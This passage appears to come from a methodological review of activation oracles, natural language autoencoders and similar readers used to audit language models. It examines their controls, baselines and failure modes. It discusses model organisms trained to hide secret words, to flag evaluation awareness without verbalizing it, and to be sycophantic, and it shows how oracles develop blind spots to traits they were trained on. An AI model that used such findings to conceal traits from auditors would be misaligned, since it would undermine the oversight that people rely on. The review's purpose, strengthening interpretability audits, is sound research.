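A reader that defaults to one answer can also score at chance while still picking up a useful signal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of content. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished many sycophantic responses from the others.

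The area under the ROC curve measures this. The researcher picks a threshold and counts every item that scores above it as a "yes", which correctly includes some share of the true "yes" items and wrongly includes some share of the true "no" items. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of the first share against the second. The area under this curve is the probability that a random "yes" item outscores a random "no" item, the same probability used earlier to score predictions about edits.

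Suppose the oracle gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 on three items whose correct answer is "yes", and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on three whose correct answer is "no". It answers "No" all six times, so its accuracy is 0.50. But the "yes" item scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a "yes" item with a "no" item, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or about 0.89.

On the sycophancy test, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83. If every item has the same question, an oracle without a vector gives every item the same score, and the area is exactly 0.5. In that case, 0.83 is good evidence that the oracle's answers depend on the vector, although the oracle may only have recovered the text from it. An auditor who has to make a decision still needs labelled examples to choose a threshold.

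The paper offers the reader's preference for "No" as the main explanation for the near-chance results in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. This can explain only part of them, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported areas under the ROC curve for sycophancy. A constant preference for "No" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of the scores or the area, which depends only on that ranking.

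The target model was Qwen3 32B, and the prompts came from a dataset of everyday moral disputes. A hint about the user's preference made the model switch its answer from A to B, and its reasoning then justified B without mentioning the hint. Given the model's whole turn, the oracle distinguished hinted from unhinted runs with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60. From the tokens just before the response, it predicted whether the answer would be A or B with an AUC of 0.55.

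The two results may not conflict. Jakkli and colleagues describe a dataset of 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. If each prompt contributed one independent run, the 95 per cent interval around 0.60 would run from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance and 0.83. The tasks also differ, and comparing the two oracles would require a larger test of both on the same items.

Jakkli and colleagues trained a probe on the same activations, and it reached 0.77. However, they scored the probe on its own training examples and acknowledge that it may have memorised them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the oracle missed an answer in the vectors or the vectors didn't contain one.

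### The wrong layer and too few positions

A reader can also fail because the researcher gave it the wrong vector. Torrielli and colleagues tested their Qwen3.6 27B oracle on the Taboo game with activations from different depths of the target model. The oracle named the secret word 41 per cent of the time with vectors from three quarters of the way up, but only 6 per cent with vectors from halfway up, barely above the 5 per cent that guessing could achieve. Halfway up is a common default, and a study that used only that layer would have found almost nothing.

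This oracle also returned an empty answer 14 per cent of the time, which the researchers counted as wrong. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but an empty answer doesn't show that the vector lacks the answer.

The number of vectors also matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its average correctness score was 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. An ordinary Qwen3 8B that read the full text scored about the same as the oracle with 20 activations and lower than the oracle with 50.

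Some of that improvement may come from text inversion, since 50 activations also let the oracle reconstruct 50 tokens. The oracle's lead over a model with the full text suggests that text inversion does not explain all of it, although the oracle's training in answering such questions may have helped. Either way, the score with a single activation badly underestimated what the oracle could do.

The same applies to natural language autoencoders, which read one activation at a time. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the secret word appeared at no more than 27 per cent of positions, so a researcher who read one position at random would miss it at least 73 per cent of the time.

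### Oracles that can't report the word they trained on

The clearest case of a failing reader comes from Bersia and Gaintseva, who fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained activation oracles with the usual questions and answers, changing only the model that supplied the training activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

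The table gives results for models that learned to give helpful hints, with no other data mixed into their fine-tuning. A looser score also accepts closely associated words, such as "banner" for "flag".

| Activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3 8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

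With models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The best evidence that the vectors held the word is that the ordinary oracle scored 94 per cent when reading the same target models. A second reader can therefore do the job of a probe, and it needs no training labels and answers in plain language. The blind spot also depends on the oracle's training. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

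Bersia and Gaintseva then looked for the word inside the oracle. When the target was giving hints, linear probes on the oracle's late-layer activations identified the hidden word, out of five, about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for probes on the ordinary oracle. But when they applied the "leaf" oracle's output layer to the same activations, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among the possible next tokens, compared with 3 in the ordinary oracle. They conclude that the oracle still represents the word and has learned not to convert it into an answer.

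They also trained a related set of probes on the target models' activations. These probes were more than 98 per cent accurate even while the target was answering questions like "What is 15 times 27?" They interpret this result cautiously because activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise individual models instead of the words those models hid. That explanation is less likely because, in a further check, probes trained on one model also worked on others that hid the same word.

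The results from the probes inside the oracle call for more caution. The probes used activations averaged over the oracle's own answer, so they could have picked up what it wrote. If the oracle always wrote "tree" for the "leaf" model, a probe could easily identify that model even if the oracle didn't represent "leaf". The probes were most accurate, at about 98 per cent, in the fourth layer. The paper gives layer 18 as the point of injection, and if that is right, information from the vector could have reached the fourth layer only through the words the oracle had already written.

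Bersia and Gaintseva got firmer evidence by removing the oracle's training updates from one block of layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the hidden word's probability most consistently, so the updates there were suppressing a word that the rest of the oracle could still recover.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in a separate study. They built oracles on top of small OLMo 2 models that prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military contexts. The Italian-food oracle detected the submarine habit about as well as an ordinary oracle did but usually missed the food preference, while the submarine oracle detected the food preference but usually missed the submarine habit. Oracles built on Gemma 2 9B Taboo models also did much worse on their own model's secret word.

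Their explanation, which they call speculative, extends the earlier split of a vector into a mean and an item-specific part:

v = μ + q + d

Here q is what the fine-tuning added and d is what the current text contributes. The training questions are all about the text, so the correct answers depend only on d, not on μ or q. An oracle that sees q throughout its training learns to ignore it, as it ignores μ. An ordinary oracle first receives q during the audit, so it has not learned to ignore it.

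If this is right, an oracle is least reliable for traits that were already present in the model it trained on. Developers can often keep a copy of a model from before a fine-tuning step, but no copy clearly predates a trait that emerged gradually in pretraining. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle performs when it is built on the model under study.

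### When the probes fail as well

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe a case in which a probe doesn't settle whether the activations hold the answer. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognises that somebody is testing it, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each response, and they tried to predict that label from earlier activations with ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into vocabulary words, and an activation oracle.

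The oracle had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". Donnelly and colleagues compared its scores for the two words and averaged over both orders of the options, so a preference for the first option could not determine the result. Nothing they tried predicted the symbol reliably.

The activations may still have contained the information, even though the methods failed to read it. The team fitted all the methods on the original model, before the special training, so that they couldn't learn what the symbol meant. The probes may have failed because the special training changed how the model represents a test. Training a new probe directly on the symbol would avoid this problem, but the probe might then detect the model's plan to write § without detecting the reason for it.

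A system prompt that says the interaction is an evaluation can serve as a positive control. On one set of harmful requests, the model wrote the symbol in 2.6 per cent of responses when the prompt only named the fictional model family it had learned to identify with, and in 93.9 per cent when the prompt also said that the interaction was an evaluation. An oracle that couldn't report "evaluation" from the activations in the second condition would be unfit for the harder cases. Even if it could, it might only have recovered the sentence in the prompt.

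### Why planted signals may be easier to read

Adding a signal to the target's activations avoids that problem because the prompt stays the same. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the target's activations at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the target's reply to a question about its day was almost unchanged, and a language model that read the reply detected nothing, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". By 0.5 the target was writing "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1 it produced only a string of fours.

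This is a successful positive control, and text inversion can't easily explain it. It would be stronger if the post quoted the oracle's answers at zero strength. At 0.15, the oracle also answered that the target felt "adventurous and eager to explore new places", which could describe many cheerful replies. The test may also have suited the oracle unusually well, because its training data include the LatentQA questions about assistants with assigned personas, and "Be a pirate" is one of LatentQA's examples.

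A steering vector is also an unusually simple signal. The researcher adds one fixed direction for one concept, whereas a belief that the target forms while reading may be spread over many tokens and mixed with information about the rest of the text. Success with steering shows that the oracle can detect such a direction, but not that it can read an ordinary state.

Fine-tuned test models may be easy to read for the same reason. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a nearly constant direction, even on unrelated text. When they removed this shift, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. They interpret the shift as overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model can do well by always representing it. Jakkli and colleagues suggest the shift resembles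 the effect of adding a steering vector, which could explain why oracles do so well on such models.

How a test model learned its behaviour also affects how often a reader reveals it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained "students", which acquired a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. An activation oracle led an investigator to the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent for the students.

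A quirk may therefore be harder to find in one model than in another that behaves the same way. The low figure for students could mean that their activations on unrelated prompts contain less information about the quirk, or that they contain it in a form the oracle can't read.

Mixing ordinary data into the training is a less dependable way to make the test harder. Minder and colleagues found that it weakened the traces they could read. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

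More realistic models aren't always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which words they make likely. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more visible its quirk tended to be (correlation 0.76). Some test models may therefore be hard to read because crude training damaged them. In the team's own models with medical biases, the correlation between general ability and readability was positive for some biases and negative for others.

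Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several versions of the same quirk, including student models. For a positive control, this means starting with a version in which the quirk should be easy to detect, then moving to harder ones. If the reader detects the quirk only in the easiest version, its failure on an ordinary model is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

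## Which published tools report these controls, and with what result

A team that introduces a new reader can run most of these controls with little extra work, because it already has the vectors, the questions and a way to score the answers. Four papers from 2026 give some idea of how often teams run them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, by Zhao and colleagues, each present a new reader for activations from short texts. Meng and colleagues present one for sparse autoencoder features. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applies existing readers to differences between models.

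In the table, "reported" means that the paper includes results for the control, and "related" means that it includes results for a similar one. "Not found" means only that the control does not appear in the paper, and the tool might still pass it.

| Paper | No injection | Zero or mean | Random | Shuffled or swapped | Text-only baseline | Scale sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Reported: much weaker on facts and gist | Not found | Related: untrained adapter, no improvement | Related: mismatched pairs in training | Not found | Not found |
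| Meng and colleagues | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found (a feature has no input text) | Reported: stable from 0.1 to 1.0, with a new reader at each strength |
| *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* | Not found | Not found | Not found | Reported: wrong secret words rare, except "book" and "song" | Related: agent without activations, 1.80 against 2.67 | Not found |
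| Zhao and colleagues | Related: answering model with no readout, 0.07 against 0.77 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Reported: 0.99 against 0.77 | Not found |

Each of the four papers reports one of the six controls, and no two report the same one. Of the other 20 entries, four are related experiments and 16 are empty. None of the papers gives its trained reader a zero, mean or random vector. These counts are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and they exclude the papers that introduced Patchscopes, SelfIE, LatentQA, Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders.

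### A trained reader without its vectors

The tool in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* lets one language model, the decoder, answer questions about the activations of several others. A small network, the adapter, turns an activation vector from the model being read into 64 embeddings, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. The researchers first train only the adapter, until the unmodified decoder can partly reconstruct the text that produced each vector. They then train both the adapter and the decoder on about 950,000 questions and answers.

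With two trained parts, the researchers could test each one separately. They compared six versions of the system.

| Version | Nearest control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder, question only | No injection, untrained reader | Poor, especially on facts |
| Original decoder with an untrained adapter | Scrambled vector, untrained reader | No improvement |
| Original decoder with the reconstruction adapter | None | Modest improvement |
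| System trained on mismatched vectors and texts | Shuffle during training | Plotted, but not discussed |
| Fine-tuned decoder without the adapter's output | No injection, trained reader | Much better on classification, still weak on facts and gist |
| Full system | Real vector | Best on facts and gist |

The version with a fine-tuned decoder and no adapter output is the most useful. The decoder had learned from all the questions and answers but received nothing from the target, so this version measures the prior of a trained reader. That prior was enough to raise scores on classification questions, such as the sentiment of a film review, but not on questions about facts in the text or on summaries. As with any no-injection control on a trained reader, part of the drop in scores may come from the unfamiliar prompt.

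The wording of the questions may explain the difference. For Wikipedia passages, the model that wrote the questions had to refer to the subject as "this person" or "this place", and could not copy four or more words in a row. For the other texts, its instructions ruled out generic questions such as "What is the overall tone?", which favours questions about the passage's content. One test question mentions "the growing demand for SSDs", which reveals the subject to a reader without any vector.

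The paper compares its tool with earlier ones using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer matches the reference in the same word order. On classification questions about Llama 3.1 8B, the new tool scored 0.286, an activation oracle 0.288 and LatentQA 0.291. All three had trained on similar questions. If the tools can get most of that score without a vector, the near tie is weak evidence of how well any of them reads activations. Their scores differed more on facts (0.295, 0.263 and 0.280, in the same order), where the vector also made a clear difference.

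The untrained adapter is a weaker control than it may seem, because its output still depends on the target's vector, in a form the decoder has never learned to interpret. This control shows that 64 arbitrary embeddings do not help an ordinary decoder, but not what the trained system would write if given noise.

Training on mismatched pairs resembles training on noise, as in the EEG study, so the score would be a good floor for the full system. A simpler test would run the full system unchanged and give each of the 1,500 test questions another item's vector.

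Even with the right vector, the answers were often wrong in detail. Two judge models scored 50 answers per task against the source texts, from 0 to 5. On fact questions, 64 to 70 per cent of the answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24 to 30 per cent did for details. On summaries, 8 to 16 per cent did for topic and 4 to 6 per cent for details. According to one source text, Syria had withdrawn security forces from several places in Lebanon, but the readout described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. The two share enough words for an overlap score to give partial credit. Comparing each readout with another item's reference answer would show how much credit unrelated answers receive.

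### An agreement score without a measured floor

In Meng and colleagues' work, the judge model accepted the default Gemma 3 27B reader's explanation as matching the existing label for 52.3 per cent of 1,000 features. The judge accepts synonyms, broader or narrower concepts, and anything strongly associated with the label, so some explanations would match by chance.

If the judge accepts a share f of unrelated pairs, and the reader really identifies a share t of the features, the observed score is

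t + (1 − t) · f

If f were 10 per cent, a score of 52.3 per cent would mean that t is 47 per cent. The paper does not measure f, but the score of one of its weakest readers suggests that f is small. This reader, trained on Gemma 3 1B and given features at layer 22, scored only 3.9 per cent on its own 1,000 features after 12,000 training examples. It learned from the same kind of labels as the default reader, and the same judge scored it. If it had learned what labels usually look like, then guessing in that style scores no more than about 4 per cent, and t for the default reader would be about 50 per cent.

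This estimate is rough, because the two readers explain different features and a larger model may guess better. But it helps interpret the result at a strength of 0.01, where the score was still 18.9 per cent. A faint signal from the vector now seems more likely to explain that score than typical labels alone.

The researchers could measure this directly, without new readouts, by shuffling the 1,000 labels and having the judge compare each explanation with the wrong label. The no-injection control would need only one new readout, from a run without a vector. Every feature gets the same prompt and the reader always outputs its most probable next token, so that run would give the default explanation for the whole test set.

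The scores also apply only to a selected group of features. Before building the dataset, the team inspected 200 random features of one sparse autoencoder by hand. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts had no clear pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. The team therefore used a judge model to filter the features for training and testing. Filtering is sensible for an evaluation that depends on labels, but 52.3 per cent is therefore not the chance of a correct explanation for a feature picked at random.

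When the reader and the label disagree, the reader may sometimes be more accurate. One feature's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the reader produced "forever". In the texts that activated this feature most, activation always peaked on the word "forever". Another feature's label was "energetic social activities and atmospheres", while the reader produced "lively atmosphere". Activation in that feature's top texts always peaked on "lively". These are selected examples, but they show how a researcher can check a readout against evidence that the reader never received.

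The same reader also scored 64.4 per cent on a smaller dictionary that it had not been trained on, from the same layer of the same model. This makes it less likely that the reader had only memorised which label goes with which vector. However, dictionaries for the same layer can contain very similar directions, so some of the new features may have had near copies in the training data. Reporting the score by distance from the nearest training feature would show how much any near copies raised it.

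### An auditor with and without the readouts

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses the grid of secret words described earlier as its swap control. It also reports a baseline without activations for three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An agent has to work out what the fine-tuning was about, and a judge grades its answer from 1 to 5. The agent normally gets only a reading tool's output, but in the baseline it gets no tool and can instead put up to five prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model.

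| Fine-tuned to give | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | No activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Encouragement for extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three tools beat the baseline on average, but the activation oracle scored 2.00 on the medical model, hardly more than the agent without activations. The comparison covers only three models, and each figure is the average of five gradings, so the order of the tools could easily change with other models.

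This baseline measures how much a tool helps an auditor. It does not show whether another model's readouts would earn an equally good grade. The agent often mistook the genre label at the start of the autoencoder's readouts for the main finding, because the readouts mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. A judge could also grade each model's hypothesis against the other two subjects, which would reveal any score that comes from such general descriptions. This would take six extra comparisons per tool and no extra readouts.

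Preparing the oracle for this test exposed a problem that a shuffle would have revealed. By default, the agent would have received readouts of the first few tokens of each prompt. In Qwen2.5 those tokens belong to a fixed system prompt, so all 20 readouts would have been the same. The researchers switched to readouts of the whole sequence.

The subtracted word also serves as a control in their word analogies, in which "Greece" plus "Baghdad" minus "Athens" should give "Iraq". At the word's position, readouts mentioned one added word 27 to 34 per cent of the time and the other 45 to 78 per cent, but almost never the subtracted word. A reader that only listed the words used to make the vector would have mentioned all three. Readouts that named neither added word gave the right answer 91 to 95 per cent of the time, so the reader did not need to write "Baghdad" before it could reach "Iraq".

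### Training a reader not to invent details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* attempts to reduce false statements through training. Zhao and colleagues argue that a reader which answers questions directly mixes two steps, reading the vector and composing an answer, so nobody can tell which one went wrong. To separate the steps, they give their reader the target's activation at the last token of a text of up to 64 tokens, but no question, and the reader tries to reconstruct the text. An ordinary language model, Qwen3 32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

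The reader first learns by imitation, with every token of the original text counting equally. A wrong surname therefore costs it no more than a wrong "the". To correct this, the team samples eight reconstructions of each text and gives each one a reward:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G and D measure how well Qwen3 32B can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the text's gist (G) and one about a detail (D). Qwen3 32B also judges the answers. A measures the overlap in names and numbers between the text and the reconstruction. If the text contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", then A is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4. Leaving out "Paris" and adding "London" both lower A.

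The team then pairs the best reconstruction with the worst, provided that their rewards differ by more than 0.2. Training uses *direct preference optimization*, which minimises the average of

−log σ(β [log π(z⁺|v)/π₀(z⁺|v) − log π(z⁻|v)/π₀(z⁻|v)])

where v is the vector, z⁺ and z⁻ are the better and worse reconstructions, π is the probability under the reader in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the better text becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The team repeats the procedure for up to six rounds, each time with new samples.

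This objective rewards a reader only for accurate statements about the input text. A perfect reader would return exactly the text the target was given, and it would earn no reward for correctly reporting something the target had inferred or was hiding. The method may make a reader more accurate, but it can't produce content beyond the text except by accident.

The comparison covers five earlier methods, which the team adapted to the same data, with a single activation per text. The table gives the average of the gist and detail scores on 1,560 test texts.

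| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| Universal verbalizer | 0.492 | 0.433 |
| New reader, imitation only | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| New reader, after preference training | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| The same, built on Qwen3 4B | 0.624 | 0.638 |

The Patchscopes row is for a modified version of the published method, in which the team replaced the prompt of examples with a direct question. The universal verbalizer was at a disadvantage when reading Mistral's activations because it used the smaller Qwen3 4B as its decoder.

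The new reader had two advantages over the others. First, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote its answers, while the earlier tools generated their own. That can't explain the whole lead, since the imitation-only version used the same model and scored below LatentQA. The second advantage is harder to dismiss, because Qwen3 32B both graded the test and supplied the rewards, so preference training may have taught the reader to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly. Other judges ranked answers similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.88, but a general correlation doesn't rule out that effect.

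Preference training did not clearly reduce invention. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 4B as target and reader, one round raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334 and the detail score from 0.335 to 0.403. Both scores measure how much an answering model could recover. The accuracy of names and numbers did not improve, with overlap going from 0.232 to 0.228. Fine-tuning on the better reconstructions alone hardly changed gist and detail, so the gains came from comparing better reconstructions with worse ones.

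Later rounds also made the text more repetitive. For the reader built on Mistral, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.3 to 55.5 per cent after four rounds.

### A floor, a ceiling and ten patients

The clearest evidence in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* comes from 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, both unlike the training texts. For these two sets, Zhao and colleagues also report the answering model's scores with no text and with the original text. All the readouts come from Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers that have several valid wordings.

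| Question | No text | Activation oracle | New reader, imitation only | New reader, after preference training | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the request | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Type of harm | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Patient's complaint | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| One further finding | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Age, within two years | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
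| Sex | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Correct name | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Invented name | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The column without text changes how the others look. An accuracy of 0.70 on the patient's sex might seem respectable, but the answering model got the same score with nothing to read. After preference training, the reader had therefore lost nearly everything useful it had conveyed about sex, and most of what it had conveyed about age. On the aim of a request, by contrast, it covered about three quarters of the distance between no text and the full text:

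(0.77 − 0.07)/(0.99 − 0.07) = 0.76

The notes describe only ten fictitious patients, with 25 sentences for each. Each patient's age and sex are the same in all 25 sentences, so for these questions the test has closer to ten independent items than 250. If seven of the ten patients were male, always answering "male" would score 0.70 on sex.

The paper's most striking result is its low rate of invented names, 0.10 against 0.87 to 0.99 for the three trained tools it compares. Most of the difference comes from abstention. The answering model could answer that the reconstruction contained no name, and it invented none when it had no text. The earlier tools had trained only on questions that had an answer. The rate was even lower before preference training, at 0.06, so the improvement comes from separating reading from answering. Abstention is still an advantage for an auditor, because "not mentioned"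 is far less misleading than a false name.

The evaluation behind the oracle's 0.99 counts placeholders as invented names. In two of three published examples, the oracle gave the name as "NAME_1", a placeholder that hides real names in one of the chat datasets used for training.

Zhao and colleagues report no test with zero, mean, random or shuffled vectors, so nobody has checked the gains against control vectors. They report that fewer than 1 per cent of the reconstructions were identical to another item's. The reader's prompt never changes, so if it always chose the most probable token, different reconstructions would have to come from different vectors. With random sampling, the reconstructions could differ even if the vectors were the same. At most, the figure shows that the reconstructions depend on the vectors; it doesn't measure their accuracy.

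A shuffle could help explain two mistakes in the published examples. In the first, two of the earlier tools called a patient named Mrs Wicks "Mrs. G", a third called her "Mrs. GD", and the new reader wrote "GD". Zhao and colleagues suspect that the vector itself suggests these letters, but the readers had also trained on the same texts, so the letters might come from that training. In the second, the question asked for a medication, symptom or finding from the history of a 17-year-old with chest pain. All three earlier tools answered with warfarin, a blood thinner that his summary never mentions. LatentQA also gave warfarin for Mrs Wicks.

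The repeated drug, "warfarin", looks like a default answer to a question that asks for a medication. The odd initials, "GD", seem to come from one patient's vector. Both guesses are right if "GD" disappears and "warfarin" remains when the readers get another patient's vector.

That test would need no further reconstructions for the new reader. The researchers could give Qwen3 32B the questions about one text with the reconstruction of another. The main test has two questions per text, so this would take 3,120 answers and as many gradings. It would also supply the floor that the main test lacks. In the main test, the researchers instructed the answering model to guess and never to say that the answer was missing.

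### Patterns across tools and targets

In these papers, comparisons with other tools are more common than controls. Three of the four compare readers with one another, including both trained and untrained methods. These comparisons rank the readers but don't measure how much better any of them does than a reader given no vector. For the older tools, other teams later produced several of the control results. For example, Li and colleagues applied a text-only baseline to LatentQA, and Jakkli and colleagues ran an activation oracle without injection.

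In the two papers that tested Patchscopes and SelfIE, the trained readers scored much higher than either. But in the audit of models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training, had a higher average than both trained tools. Training also raises the score a reader can get without activations, as the fine-tuned decoder showed on classification questions. The no-injection control therefore has to use the trained reader rather than the original language model. Untrained readers need a control too, because their scores can be low enough that the prompt alone might explain them. Patchscopes scored 0.071 on ROUGE-L for Llama 3.1 8B, and without a control we can't tell whether the prompt alone would score as high.

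An adapter also helps a reader interpret activations from another model family. Li and colleagues found that a Ministral reader did badly on Llama's activations, but they did not use an adapter. With one, a reader built on Qwen3 4B did slightly better on Llama's activations than a reader built on Llama itself. Using a reader from another family has an advantage for safety work, because the reader does not start with the target model's weights.

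The type of target matters at least as much as the type of reader. The only swap result in the table comes from models fine-tuned to hide a word, where the right answer was in neither the prompt nor the reader's weights. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and Zhao and colleagues test readers on ordinary models, but only with questions about the input text. Neither design can show that a reader finds anything in an ordinary model beyond the input text. The results described earlier were mostly negative on harder questions about ordinary models, such as what is missing from a problem or which edit will change a behaviour.

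Fine-tuning can also move a target model's activations outside the range the reader learned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* measured how well the released autoencoders reconstruct activations from fine-tuned versions of their target. For Qwen2.5 7B, the fraction of variance explained rose by about 0.1 on Taboo models. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.31 on prompts that asked for the secret word. The reader became unusable on a version of Qwen trained on a large amount of code. The researchers recommend measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations before reusing a reader. If they have moved far, a failed readout is poor evidence about what they contain.

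### A minimal set of checks and its cost

The gaps in the table suggest a short list of controls that every paper on a new reader could report. Here N is the number of test questions.

| Check | What it establishes | Extra reader runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader, nothing injected | What the reader answers by default | N, or one set of samples if every item has the same prompt |
| Vector from an item with a different answer | Whether answers follow the vector | N, or none if every item has the same prompt |
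| Ordinary model with the input text | Whether the text was enough | None, but N runs of that model |
| Cases with a known answer in the vector | Whether the reader can report this kind of content | One per case |

With 1,000 questions and 100 known cases, the controls require 2,100 extra runs of the reader and 1,000 of an ordinary model. When the prompt never changes, as with natural language autoencoders and the reader by Meng and colleagues, researchers can reuse the existing readouts for the shuffle, so they need few extra runs beyond those for the 100 known cases. They can shuffle readouts in the same way for tools that answer through a second model, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues.

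Zero, mean and random vectors are not on the list, although none of the four papers reports them for a trained reader. A shuffle keeps everything that a mean or random vector keeps and is a more familiar input, and many tools can't inject a vector of zeros. A mean vector takes another N runs, but is worth adding when the claim concerns something that all the items share, such as the fact that every target is hiding a word.

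A strength test is worth adding when the researchers chose the injection scale by looking at readouts. Running the real and the shuffled vectors at half and at double the usual strength takes 4N runs, or 4,000 in this example. All of these runs have to use the same reader, which the published sweep did not do.

These runs take much less compute than training the tool. Zhao and colleagues list about 24 GPU-hours to train one activation oracle on Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.05 GPU-hours for a typical prediction run with one of the earlier tools.
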